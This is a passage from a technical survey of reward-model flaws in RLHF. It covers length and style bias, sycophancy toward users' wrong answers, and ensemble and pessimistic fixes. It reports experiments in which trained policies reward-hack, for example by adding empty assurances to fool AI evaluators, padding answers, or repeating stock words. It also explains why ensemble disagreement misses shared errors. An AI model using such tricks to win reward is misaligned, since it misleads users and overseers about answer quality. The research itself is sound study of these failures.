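Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models of several sizes on 26 million curated comparisons and tested them on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the better and the worse answer. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy condition, and the worse answer has it in the hard condition. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in both.

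Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, later tested three of these reward models for sycophancy. They took questions from four sets covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and kept only those on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt and counted how often the reward model switched to favoring the suggested answer.

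| Reward model | Easy style condition | Hard style condition | Gap | Agrees with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 54.8% | 35.5 | 43.1% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 93.0% | 59.7% | 33.3 | Not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 92.1% | 67.9% | 24.2 | Not tested |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 | 30.8% |

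Both faults shrink as the Qwen3 models get larger, even though all of them were trained on the same comparisons. Label bias can't easily explain the improvement, since a larger network should learn biased labels at least as well as a smaller one. More likely, the smaller networks relied on style and the user's opinion because they were worse at judging the answers.

Some of the smallest Qwen3 model's switching may be instability rather than sycophancy. Even when the user suggested the correct answer, the model abandoned it 16% of the time, compared with 4% for the largest model. Each model was also tested only on questions it could already answer, so the two question sets differed.

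The choice of base model matters too. The Llama model and the largest Qwen3 model have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same comparisons, but the Llama model is less sensitive to style and more often favors answers that agree with wrong suggestions. So the two exploits don't necessarily fade together, and a benchmark score for one is a poor guide to the other.

Fein and colleagues also tested two reward models from other developers. One, released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, agreed with wrong suggestions 63.3% of the time and correct ones 60.2% of the time, so whether the user was right made almost no difference. A much newer model from the Allen Institute for AI agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, but still agreed with wrong ones 58.3% of the time.

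The Allen Institute's reward model and the Llama model in the table started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, yet their rates of agreement with wrong answers are 58.3% and 30.8%. Differences in preference data and training therefore had a larger effect than the increase from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did among the Qwen3 models. But the two reward models differ in both the number and the quality of their comparisons, so we can't tell which mattered.

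On at least 23.7% of questions, each of the five reward models preferred a wrong answer that it had previously ranked below the correct one. Strong enough optimization would favor the wrong answer on those questions if the policy could produce it.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the preference for agreement by deleting one direction from the reward models' activations. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without losing something else, such as agreement with correct ones. Users are often right, so agreement, like length, is some evidence of quality.

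### A length preference that changed direction

Fein and colleagues used school math problems to separate length from quality. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

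The OpenAssistant model showed the familiar bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the correct one was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' training data, which the developers had curated to remove a preference for verbose answers.

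An exploit due to scarce data should shrink toward zero, and one due to label bias should settle at the raters' own preference. Neither prediction covers this result, because developers changed the preference expressed in the labels and overshot. A policy trained against such a reward model might leave out useful detail instead of adding padding.

A reward model can have this bias and still favor longer answers overall. On the ordinary responses in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model and 0.27 for the Llama model in the table. The Llama model's correlation may reflect real quality, since longer answers to ordinary prompts are sometimes better. The math problems avoid this ambiguity by keeping correctness fixed, but they can't be used to judge how much detail an answer to an open-ended question should have.

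### More labels or better labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also compared adding data with improving it. Using an early version of their dataset, with 16 million pairs, they found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve their starting reward model, while adding curated pairs from the same pool kept improving it. The model improved further when they reversed the labels that their curation process had marked as wrong and added those pairs back.

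Random mistakes alone would not have had this effect. Even if 40% of the labels had been reversed at random, 12 million pairs would have carried as much information as about 480,000 clean ones. The curated pairs did bring an improvement, which they should not have done if the prompts were redundant or the network was already at its limit. The most likely explanation is that many of the uncurated labels were wrong in consistent ways. However, language models did most of the curating and supplied labels for some of the benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from matching the benchmarks' standard.

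A smaller experiment varied how carefully people labeled. The same annotators worked on three comparable sets of pairs:

- When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the resulting reward model's average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4.
- When they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, it rose to 72.1.
- When they followed a full protocol, with search engines for checking facts and language models for running code, it rose to 74.2.

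Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. More unaided comparisons would presumably have repeated whatever mistakes the tools prevented.

None of these averages isolates length or sycophancy. The closest comparison for style is between the Llama model in the table and a version also trained on relabeled pairs from the 14 million that curation had discarded. The extra pairs reduced the gap between the easy and hard conditions from 10.5 points to 4.1, but this version had both more data and corrected labels.

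### People, reward models and AI judges

Reward models can also exaggerate people's weak preferences. To measure this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* edited answers to add one feature, such as length or flattery, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models it tested were all trained on an older Skywork dataset.

Averaged over five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. The reward models relied on length more than people did. This difference is hard to attribute to raters, at least if the people tested resemble those who labeled the training data.

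For sycophancy, by contrast, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so no more often. Retraining on examples that marked flattery as worse increased the reward models' disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%, because their preference for flattery was already weaker than people's. The same kind of retraining for length reduced disagreement by 3.4 points. The sycophancy pairs tested a flattering tone in answers to people's opinions, so they don't contradict the result that reward models often reward wrong answers.

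Language model judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. Developers increasingly use such judges in place of human raters, which can create a bias that the human labels don't have.

*From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026) provides a mixed example. Its reward is a weighted sum of scores on 89 criteria drawn from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. To score sycophancy, a grader checks whether the substance of an answer changes when the user's opinion is removed from the prompt. Three language models each ranked candidate answers according to the constitution, and the researchers fitted a set of weights to each model's rankings. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, as mentioned earlier, near zero for Qwen, and negative for GPT-OSS.

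Fitting a weighted sum of 89 scores takes far fewer comparisons than training a neural network, so scarce data is unlikely to explain Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy. But the criteria overlap, so the weight may reflect something that tends to accompany sycophancy. Either way, the researchers could see the weight and change it. When they penalized sycophancy, a model's ratings of the same text depended less on whether the user liked it, even for kinds of text they had left out of training.

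### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case outside the laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. With that many users, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI added to the reward were presumably plentiful, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the sycophancy.

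OpenAI also explained in its fuller account why testing missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in trial runs seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable user results. It had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy.

Those trials relied on signals such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users like being agreed with, the trials would have had the same bias as the new reward, and a larger trial would only have measured that preference more precisely. The testers, who judged by a different standard, came closest to noticing the problem.

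This is good evidence that user feedback can mislead at large scale, although the ratings were only one of several changes in the update. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

### When one exploit replaces another

A fading exploit doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is safer to optimize. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against the Llama reward model in the table, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They ran each setting four times.

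The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

A correlation between length and confidence is enough to produce this effect. Suppose both have variance 1 under the reference policy and their correlation is −0.3, perhaps because caveats add length. Suppose also that a penalty changes the reward's weight on length from 0 to −0.5. With a KL penalty of strength 0.25, the optimal policy's average confidence rises by 0.6 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.5/0.25), although the reward gives confidence no weight.

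Lamparth, Fein and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a method removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or overcorrected it. This is true even if the evaluator knows each response's true reward, because optimization may lead to responses outside the set. None of the 30 published bias-reduction methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. The same limit applies to the improvements in the table, which were also measured on fixed responses. The falling length of answers in the best-of-256 experiment is stronger evidence, because the preference models selected those answers, but it covers only length.

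### What each comparison holds fixed

Comparing old reward models with new ones can't settle whether scale removes these exploits, because newer models differ in their data, base model, size and training. Three comparisons come closer:

- **Size, with the same 15 million votes.** Reliance on length and formatting tended to fall as the preference models grew.
- **Size, with the same 26 million curated comparisons.** Sensitivity to style fell across four Qwen3 models, and agreement with wrong answers fell between the smallest and the largest.
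- **Amount of data, with one source and a fixed model size.** Reliance on length and formatting tended to fall as Wang, Lin and colleagues used more votes.

Even these are imperfect, because larger base models also learned more in pretraining, so part of their advantage may not come from preference data. Each model was also trained on each vote only once, so more votes meant more training.

This evidence supports the view that small models and small datasets cause part of the length exploit. It is also consistent with raters valuing length itself, since voters' choices favored longer answers too. Later curation changed the preference for longer answers, and reversed it in some reward models, but did not establish how much weight length deserves.

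There is less evidence on sycophancy. Only one of these comparisons measures it, with two model sizes and a single dataset, so it can't show whether more preference data would help. Even the larger model's 23.7% could still fall, or it could be close to a floor set by its labels. With unlimited data, the reward model would approach the rate at which the people and language models who labeled the data would themselves choose the user's wrong answer, but Fein and colleagues did not measure that rate.

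## What ensembles and pessimistic rewards remove in experiments

To be pessimistic about a reward model with billions of weights, developers need a substitute for the confidence bound used in the theory. They usually train an ensemble of several reward models and treat a response's reward as uncertain when the models' scores for it differ.

Coste and colleagues tried this in their version of the gold-reward experiment. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. They then combined the five scores in three ways:

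- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models give an ordinary answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange answer scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0. The strange answer has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0, because one model is badly wrong about it. Taking the minimum favors the ordinary answer, 0.9 against 0.1. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean also favors it, since with λ = 0.5 the strange answer's score falls to −0.6 and the ordinary answer's stays near 1.0.

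Disagreement of this kind mainly measures how differently the networks generalize from the same comparisons, so it is not quite a standard error. In the three-response example, response C won six of its seven comparisons by luck. Five models that can give C any score will all arrive at about 1.8 if they learn from those same seven comparisons. Training each model on a different random sample of the comparisons would restore some of the disagreement, but Coste and colleagues gave every model all the data because models trained on less perform worse.

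### Results with gold labels

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance led to no overoptimization in either condition, but using the mean reward led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

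Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean, but only by about 20% when the objective also penalized variance. This shows that optimization favors responses on which the models disagree, and that a variance penalty can largely prevent this.

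As in the original gold-reward experiment, the labels had no consistent bias, so these results show only that ensembles help against estimation error.

### Exploits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They suspected that reward models built on one pretrained network would be too alike, so they pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five networks of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each network five times for each task.

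The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons but disagreed once optimization began. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. For best-of-N on Reddit summaries, with the largest networks and the mean score, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's in

- 85.3% of cases for single reward models
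- 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed
- 90% for ensembles that differed in pretraining seed

Under PPO, scores from the larger reward model used for evaluation eventually fell for many single reward models and many fine-tuning ensembles, but for pretraining ensembles only when the members were of the smallest size. However, the larger model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was used to evaluate. An evaluation that instead prompted a separate language model to compare the answers showed more reward hacking.

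Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies that no ensemble had prevented, and found five:

- **Lists.** Policies trained to be helpful put about half of their answers in list form. In the comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists.
- **Long summaries.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- **Copying.** The longest sequence that a summary shared with its post also doubled.
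- **Short summaries.** Policies rewarded for factual consistency wrote less and less.
- **Missing numbers.** The same policies left out figures.

Training against a single member usually produced the same change as training against the ensemble, so averaging had nothing to cancel.

The mistakes that ensemble members share probably have several causes, so an error that an ensemble fails to remove is not necessarily due to label bias. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more from the source, so optimization may have magnified a real preference of the raters. Raters showed no such overall preference for lists, which suggests that the models made the same extrapolation error. A summary that makes few claims has fewer chances of being wrong, so a reward for factual consistency alone would favor it even with perfect labels.

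### What averaging cancels

Afrin and Shihab give the algebra behind these results. Suppose each of J reward models has the error c + u, where c is the same for every model and u is independent from one model to the next. Then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u),

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. Averaging shrinks only u, and disagreement measures only u. The table works this out for two ensembles whose members are equally inaccurate individually, with an error variance of 1.25.

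| Var(c) | Var(u) | Members | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 50 | 1.005 | 0.245 |

The members of the second ensemble disagree far less, but the ensemble is far less accurate. A developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose the worse ensemble.

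The first ensemble matches the earlier best-of-100 example, where raters' liking for length contributed 0.25 to the error variance and noise from 1,000 comparisons contributed 1. If each member had its own 1,000 comparisons, averaging five would raise the expected quality of the selected response from 1.67 to 2.08, and averaging fifty would raise it to 2.23. A single model trained on all 50,000 comparisons would do as well as the ensemble of fifty. Raters' preference for length limits both approaches to at most 2.24.

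Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the highest score among K responses exceeds that response's true quality. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average excess is at most √(2 × error variance × log K), apart from any constant offset. For K = 100 and the first ensemble, this bound is 3.4 with one member, 2.0 with five and 1.6 with fifty. Adding more members can't lower it below 1.5.

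### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer cannot estimate c from the scores and subtract it without further assumptions or outside information. If any pattern of shared errors is added to the true reward and subtracted from every model's error, all the scores stay the same, and so does every statistic calculated from them.

Suppose every member of an ensemble scores a short correct answer 1.0 and a padded one 1.3. The padded answer may be worth 1.3, or it may be worth 0.6 and every member overrates it by 0.7. The scores and the disagreement between members are the same in both cases, so neither a larger ensemble nor a better way of combining the scores can distinguish them.

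Afrin and Shihab's audits of real reward models suggest that much of the error is shared. Four models from three families, two of them built on the same architecture, reduced error variance about as much as 1.5 independent models would. If the errors of every pair of models were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.55, and even an unlimited number of such models would reduce variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones. The true reduction may be somewhat larger, because the audits measured errors against another reward model, whose own random errors look like errors shared by all the others.

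A second audit used school math problems, whose answers can be checked. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a perfect judge would have picked a correct one for 36.7% of the 120 test problems. The mean of five reward models picked a correct one for 10.0%, about 3 percentage points better than single models on average. The minimum and the disagreement penalty each reached 10.8%, which is one more problem than the mean. Only 3% of the language model's solutions were correct, so the test may be weak evidence about stronger models. Still, averaging left most of the gap to the perfect judge, and using the minimum or the disagreement penalty instead hardly reduced it further.

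### Four evaluators, one exploit

Different seeds add modest diversity to an ensemble, and developers could instead combine models from different companies. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this with language models as evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school math problems and asked an evaluator whether its answer was correct. The model was rewarded when the evaluator gave a high probability to "Yes". The evaluator did not see the correct answer.

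When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. As training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances, such as calling the answer's correctness "the only logical conclusion".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgments of four evaluators: the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the model found templates that most of the evaluators accepted. The evaluators had not learned from a common set of preference comparisons, so a shortage of such comparisons can't have caused the shared weakness. (Showing the evaluator the right answer on just 1% of problems largely prevented the collapse.)

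This experiment tested the mean, which is not a pessimistic rule. Taking the minimum might have helped if one evaluator usually rejected the templates, but it would not have helped against a template that all four accepted.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

A developer can also build the pessimism into a single reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

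average score of its own best-of-N picks − average score of a reference policy's responses + β × loss on the comparisons.

The first two terms lower the scores of whatever the reward model currently scores highest. The third keeps the model consistent with the raters' choices. Scores therefore stay high mainly where the comparisons support them. The method resembles the adversary of Liu, Lu and colleagues but has no KL penalty.

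Xu and colleagues tested it on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. They ran PPO with and without a KL penalty and had a larger language model compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to severe overoptimization but the pessimistic reward did not, even though the policy trained on it moved 114 nats from its starting point. The pessimistic reward replaced the KL penalty in this experiment but did not clearly produce better summaries, since the best results in the table, 40.8% and 40.2%, are almost equal. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) reports that two other pessimistic methods also avoided reward hacking in settings where standard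 methods needed strong KL penalties.

The accompanying theorem assumes that the model class contains the true reward and that raters follow that reward, so the theorem covers only estimation error. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, makes the broader empirical claim that the ordinary reward model favored long responses, while the pessimistic one showed little bias toward them.

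That result would be surprising if the raters themselves liked length. In the earlier example, raters give quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, and the two are independent and normally distributed. With plentiful comparisons, the pessimistic objective shrinks both weights by the same proportion. The ratio stays at 0.5, so best-of-N picks the same response as before. Fine-tuning can change the ratio if the comparisons determine the value of length less precisely than that of quality, or if real features are less symmetric than these. The reported improvement is therefore consistent with a length preference that the comparisons only weakly supported, and it doesn't show that pessimism can correct what raters consistently prefer.

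### A conservative policy with an ordinary reward

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) seems to show pessimism making reward hacking worse. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, with higher levels keeping the policy closer to the reference policy. They then trained each version further against three reward models and checked its accuracy on school math problems. Their measure of reward hacking rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

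The experiment varied how conservative the policy was. Its reward was not pessimistic, because the second stage maximized the mean of the three models' scores and used their disagreement only for analysis. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments with minimums, penalties or pessimistic fine-tuning. At most, it suggests that being cautious in the first stage may not protect a policy if the second stage isn't cautious too.

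Even that conclusion rests on little evidence. Three values would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The hacking measure divides the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. In the least conservative run, the difference fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide by about a ten-millionth. The measure would then show little hacking in that run, whatever the policy did.

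The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes the policy's output less varied, but the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of that variety. In their appendix proof, they conclude that entropy rises with conservatism, the opposite of the proposition they set out to prove.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Reward models in an ensemble can agree because they share an error, so some methods measure how unusual a response is instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network on the policy's typical responses to predict a reward model's internal features. The network predicts less accurately on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward. It could therefore penalize an unusual response even if every reward model in an ensemble overrated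 it.

They applied this "caution" penalty to a 3-billion-parameter language model with best-of-512. The predictor had seen only responses to school math problems.

| Test | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder math | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school math, the combination reached 82.6% accuracy, which also beat the reward model's best result at any N, 79.3%. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

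On the two harder tests, the best strategy would have been to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer. Much of the penalty's benefit there came from reducing the influence of a bad reward model, and the penalty provided no better information about which answers were right. The approach also depends on errors being unusual. If a policy often pads its answers and raters like padding, the padded answers are typical, so the penalty doesn't reduce their reward.

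### When uncertainty fails to bound the error

The April 2026 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* builds a method on its assumption that uncertainty bounds misspecification. The method divides an action's estimated value by

1 + λ × (weighted sum of model disagreement and annotator disagreement).

The paper tests the method on simulated agents rather than language models. In a 10-by-10 grid, an agent could reach a goal worth 10 points or repeatedly visit traps, which gave 4 points per visit but which the designer wanted it to avoid. With three simulated annotators supplying noisy rewards, the method cut trap visits by 93.6%, from about 43 per episode to 2.7. However, the agent's average reward was only 1.23. Since 2.7 trap visits alone would give about 11 points, the agent probably lost most of that to other penalties and seldom reached the goal.

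The assumption is reasonable for errors on which models extrapolate differently or annotators disagree. It is least useful when the models and the annotators all agree on the wrong score. In the three-response example, dividing by uncertainty fails for the same reason as subtracting it. The padded answer B and the correct answer A have the same standard error, so B stays ahead for any λ.

A developer could still make the assumption true by choosing a large enough function. The function would have to be at least 0.7 (B's error) at an uncertainty of 0.02, and at least 1.8 at an uncertainty of 1 to cover the rare response C. Subtracting those amounts gives lower bounds of 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. These bounds are valid because none exceeds the response's true reward, but the developer still picks B and loses 0.4. To choose the function, the developer would also have needed to know the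 size of the raters' error, and could not have learned it from disagreement among the models or among the annotators.

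## How to tell a shortage of data from rater bias

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a counseling model learned to open about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and a creative-writing model used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. A team that finds such an exploit has to decide whether to collect more comparisons, train a larger reward model or change how people label. Disagreement within an ensemble can't guide this decision, because it doesn't reveal errors that the members share. The team needs new training runs and new human judgments.

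### Isolating the exploit

The results are easiest to interpret when the team uses matched pairs, meaning two versions of one answer that differ only in the exploit. In ordinary pairs, the answer with the exploit may also be better in other ways. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied a case where better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant bias. The AI judge that labeled the training data preferred the unbiased version in 79.4% of matched pairs, but the reward model trained on its labels scored the biased version higher in 76.9%. People chose a biased answer over an unbiased one in 36% of ordinary pairs and did the reverse in 1%, so relabeling those pairs would have wrongly suggested that people liked the bias.

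To build matched pairs, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. Each pair compares the two rewrites, so both versions contain artifacts of rewriting. The benchmark in *HARVE* (2026) has 1,203 pairs in which the flawed answer matches the good one in length, structure and register.

Rewriting an answer can still change more than the feature being tested. For example, one longer answer in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, which is information as well as padding. Searching existing data takes less work. *BiasReducer* (2026) did this to find 1,000 pairs where people had rejected a longer or more heavily formatted answer. Such pairs can test a reward model, but they can't show how often people like long answers, because people's choices determined which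 pairs were included.

### Training on growing subsets

The team can train reward models on increasing amounts of its data and record how often each one favors the exploit in matched pairs where the exploit makes the answer worse. It then fits

error = floor + c × n^(−a),

where n is the number of comparisons. A floor of zero would mean that more data of the same kind eventually removes the error.

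Suppose the error is 30.0% with 10,000 comparisons, 27.0% with 20,000, 24.4% with 40,000 and 22.0% with 80,000. Two very different formulas fit these results:

| Comparisons | No floor: 1.194 × n^(−0.15) | Floor of 18%: 0.18 + 12.3 × n^(−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| 20,000 | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| 40,000 | 24.4% | 24.2% |
| 80,000 | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| 1 million | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| 100 million | 7.5% | 18.1% |

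Over the range tested, the formulas differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 matched pairs, each measured error rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and reducing that to 0.2 would take about 47,000 pairs. If the exponent can vary, any floor from 0 to 18% fits the four results to within half a point. A slow decline can therefore look like a floor, so the team can't conclude from this fit that its raters are biased.

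The two formulas are easier to tell apart with smaller subsets than with larger ones. At 2,500 comparisons, the formulas predict 36.9% and 42.6%. But Gao and colleagues found that their proxy reward models did little better than guessing below about 2,000 comparisons, so very small subsets may not follow the same curve.

Average accuracy on held-out comparisons is too coarse a measure for this test. Retraining the counseling reward model on exploited outputs barely changed its accuracy, even though the next policy mostly used different exploits. The new labels came from an AI judge and the old reward model, so the experiment can't show whether the psychologists who provided the original labels would have rejected the exploits.

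Even a real floor may arise because the raters like the exploit, because the network is too limited to learn the right preference, or because every subset lacks the relevant comparisons. Repeating the test with a larger reward model can reveal a network that is too limited. The team can also add matched pairs with labels it trusts to the training data. If a few hundred of these pairs remove the exploit, the network can learn the right preference. The raters may still be biased, though, because the trusted labels would also outweigh biased ones.

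An error that grows with more data is stronger evidence of rater bias, provided the models trained on larger subsets weren't also trained for longer.

### Asking the original raters

The next test is to send the matched pairs to the people who labeled the training data, with the same instructions and no hint about the exploit. If they reject the exploit, the reward model has mislearned their preferences. If they prefer it, the team has to compare their choices with those of experts or with a checkable answer before calling the preference a bias.

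*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes close to this test. Its reward models favored the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while a majority of three people did so in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. A reward model that had learned these people's preferences exactly would have favored length and jargon only as often as they did. For list formatting, the reward models closely agreed with people, so overuse of lists might reflect what people like.

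The training data contained only a slight preference for jargon. When just one of two answers used it, the labels favored that answer 54.4% of the time. Retraining the reward models on 750 examples in which the answer with added jargon lost, along with 250 ordinary comparisons, reduced their disagreement with people about jargon by 17 points. The same method, with 1,000 examples, reduced disagreement about vague answers by 23 points. The models could evidently learn the right preference but had lacked suitable examples. The result for length is inconclusive, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 11.

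However, the preferences in the study came from online workers and, for vagueness, from the researchers themselves. If the original labelers liked jargon more than these people do, the reward models may have learned some of that preference correctly. Finding out would require judgments from the original labelers.

People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A team that relabels only the pairs in which the exploit originally won would therefore see many choices change even if nobody had come to dislike the exploit. It should use new pairs, or mix in ordinary ones to measure how often choices change without an exploit. With a hundred single judgments,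 the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the team could detect a strong preference but could not tell 53% from 50%.

Some exploits are harmful only when they recur across answers. A rater has no reason to reject a single reply that starts with "Okay", but a patient might object to seeing it in most replies. The counseling model's exploits persisted even when the researchers trained it on multi-turn conversations, where the reward model's input included the counseling model's earlier replies. For this kind of exploit, the team should show raters a batch of the policy's answers instead of one pair.

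### Checking an endorsement

The clearest way to check raters is to give them questions with known answers. The questions Fein and colleagues used to test reward models for sycophancy would also work for people, because a rater who prefers the user's wrong answer has made a mistake, however supportive that answer sounds.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* checked raters' judgments against known answers, but its main finding is now in dispute. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. They accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before RLHF and 70.2% after training against a reward model fitted to general human preferences. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. It corrected one of the experiments and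 found no evidence for the original claims. The reported increase is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but comparing raters' judgments with known answers is still a sound way to measure their errors.

An AI judge is a weaker reference. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that AI judges also favor long answers, though in a different way from people, so a disagreement between raters and an AI judge could come from the bias of either.

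### Changing the raters' conditions

If raters endorse an exploit because they are rushed, tired, or unable to check facts, their choices should change when those conditions do. The team can test this by randomly assigning the same pairs to a short or a long time limit, or to raters with or without a search engine. In the Skywork experiment, labels made with tools improved the reward model much more than unaided labels did, which suggests that such changes can matter.

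Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for the effects of strain on raters. A developer would use timestamps and rater identities to check whether choices drift during a session, whether raters at the same vendor shift together, and whether the drift is greatest after distressing prompts. It would count against their hypothesis if choices were stable after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

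One proposed test for outsiders without access to raters uses 200 prompts on the finished model, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. If rater strain shaped the reward, the model should validate the user sooner and with fewer caveats on distressing prompts than on neutral ones. But other training data or a system prompt could produce the same pattern, so a positive result wouldn't show that the raters caused it.

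A small experiment on raters can distinguish a shortage of data from rater bias. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothetical numbers, strain raises the probability of choosing the validating answer from 0.50 to 0.65. With about 85 judgments in each condition, that difference would be two standard errors. Detecting the shift to 0.53 in their mixed dataset would take about 1,100 judgments, and the developer would also have to know that unstrained raters were evenly split. The developer should vary conditions within each group of raters, so that differences between groups aren't mistaken for effects of strain.

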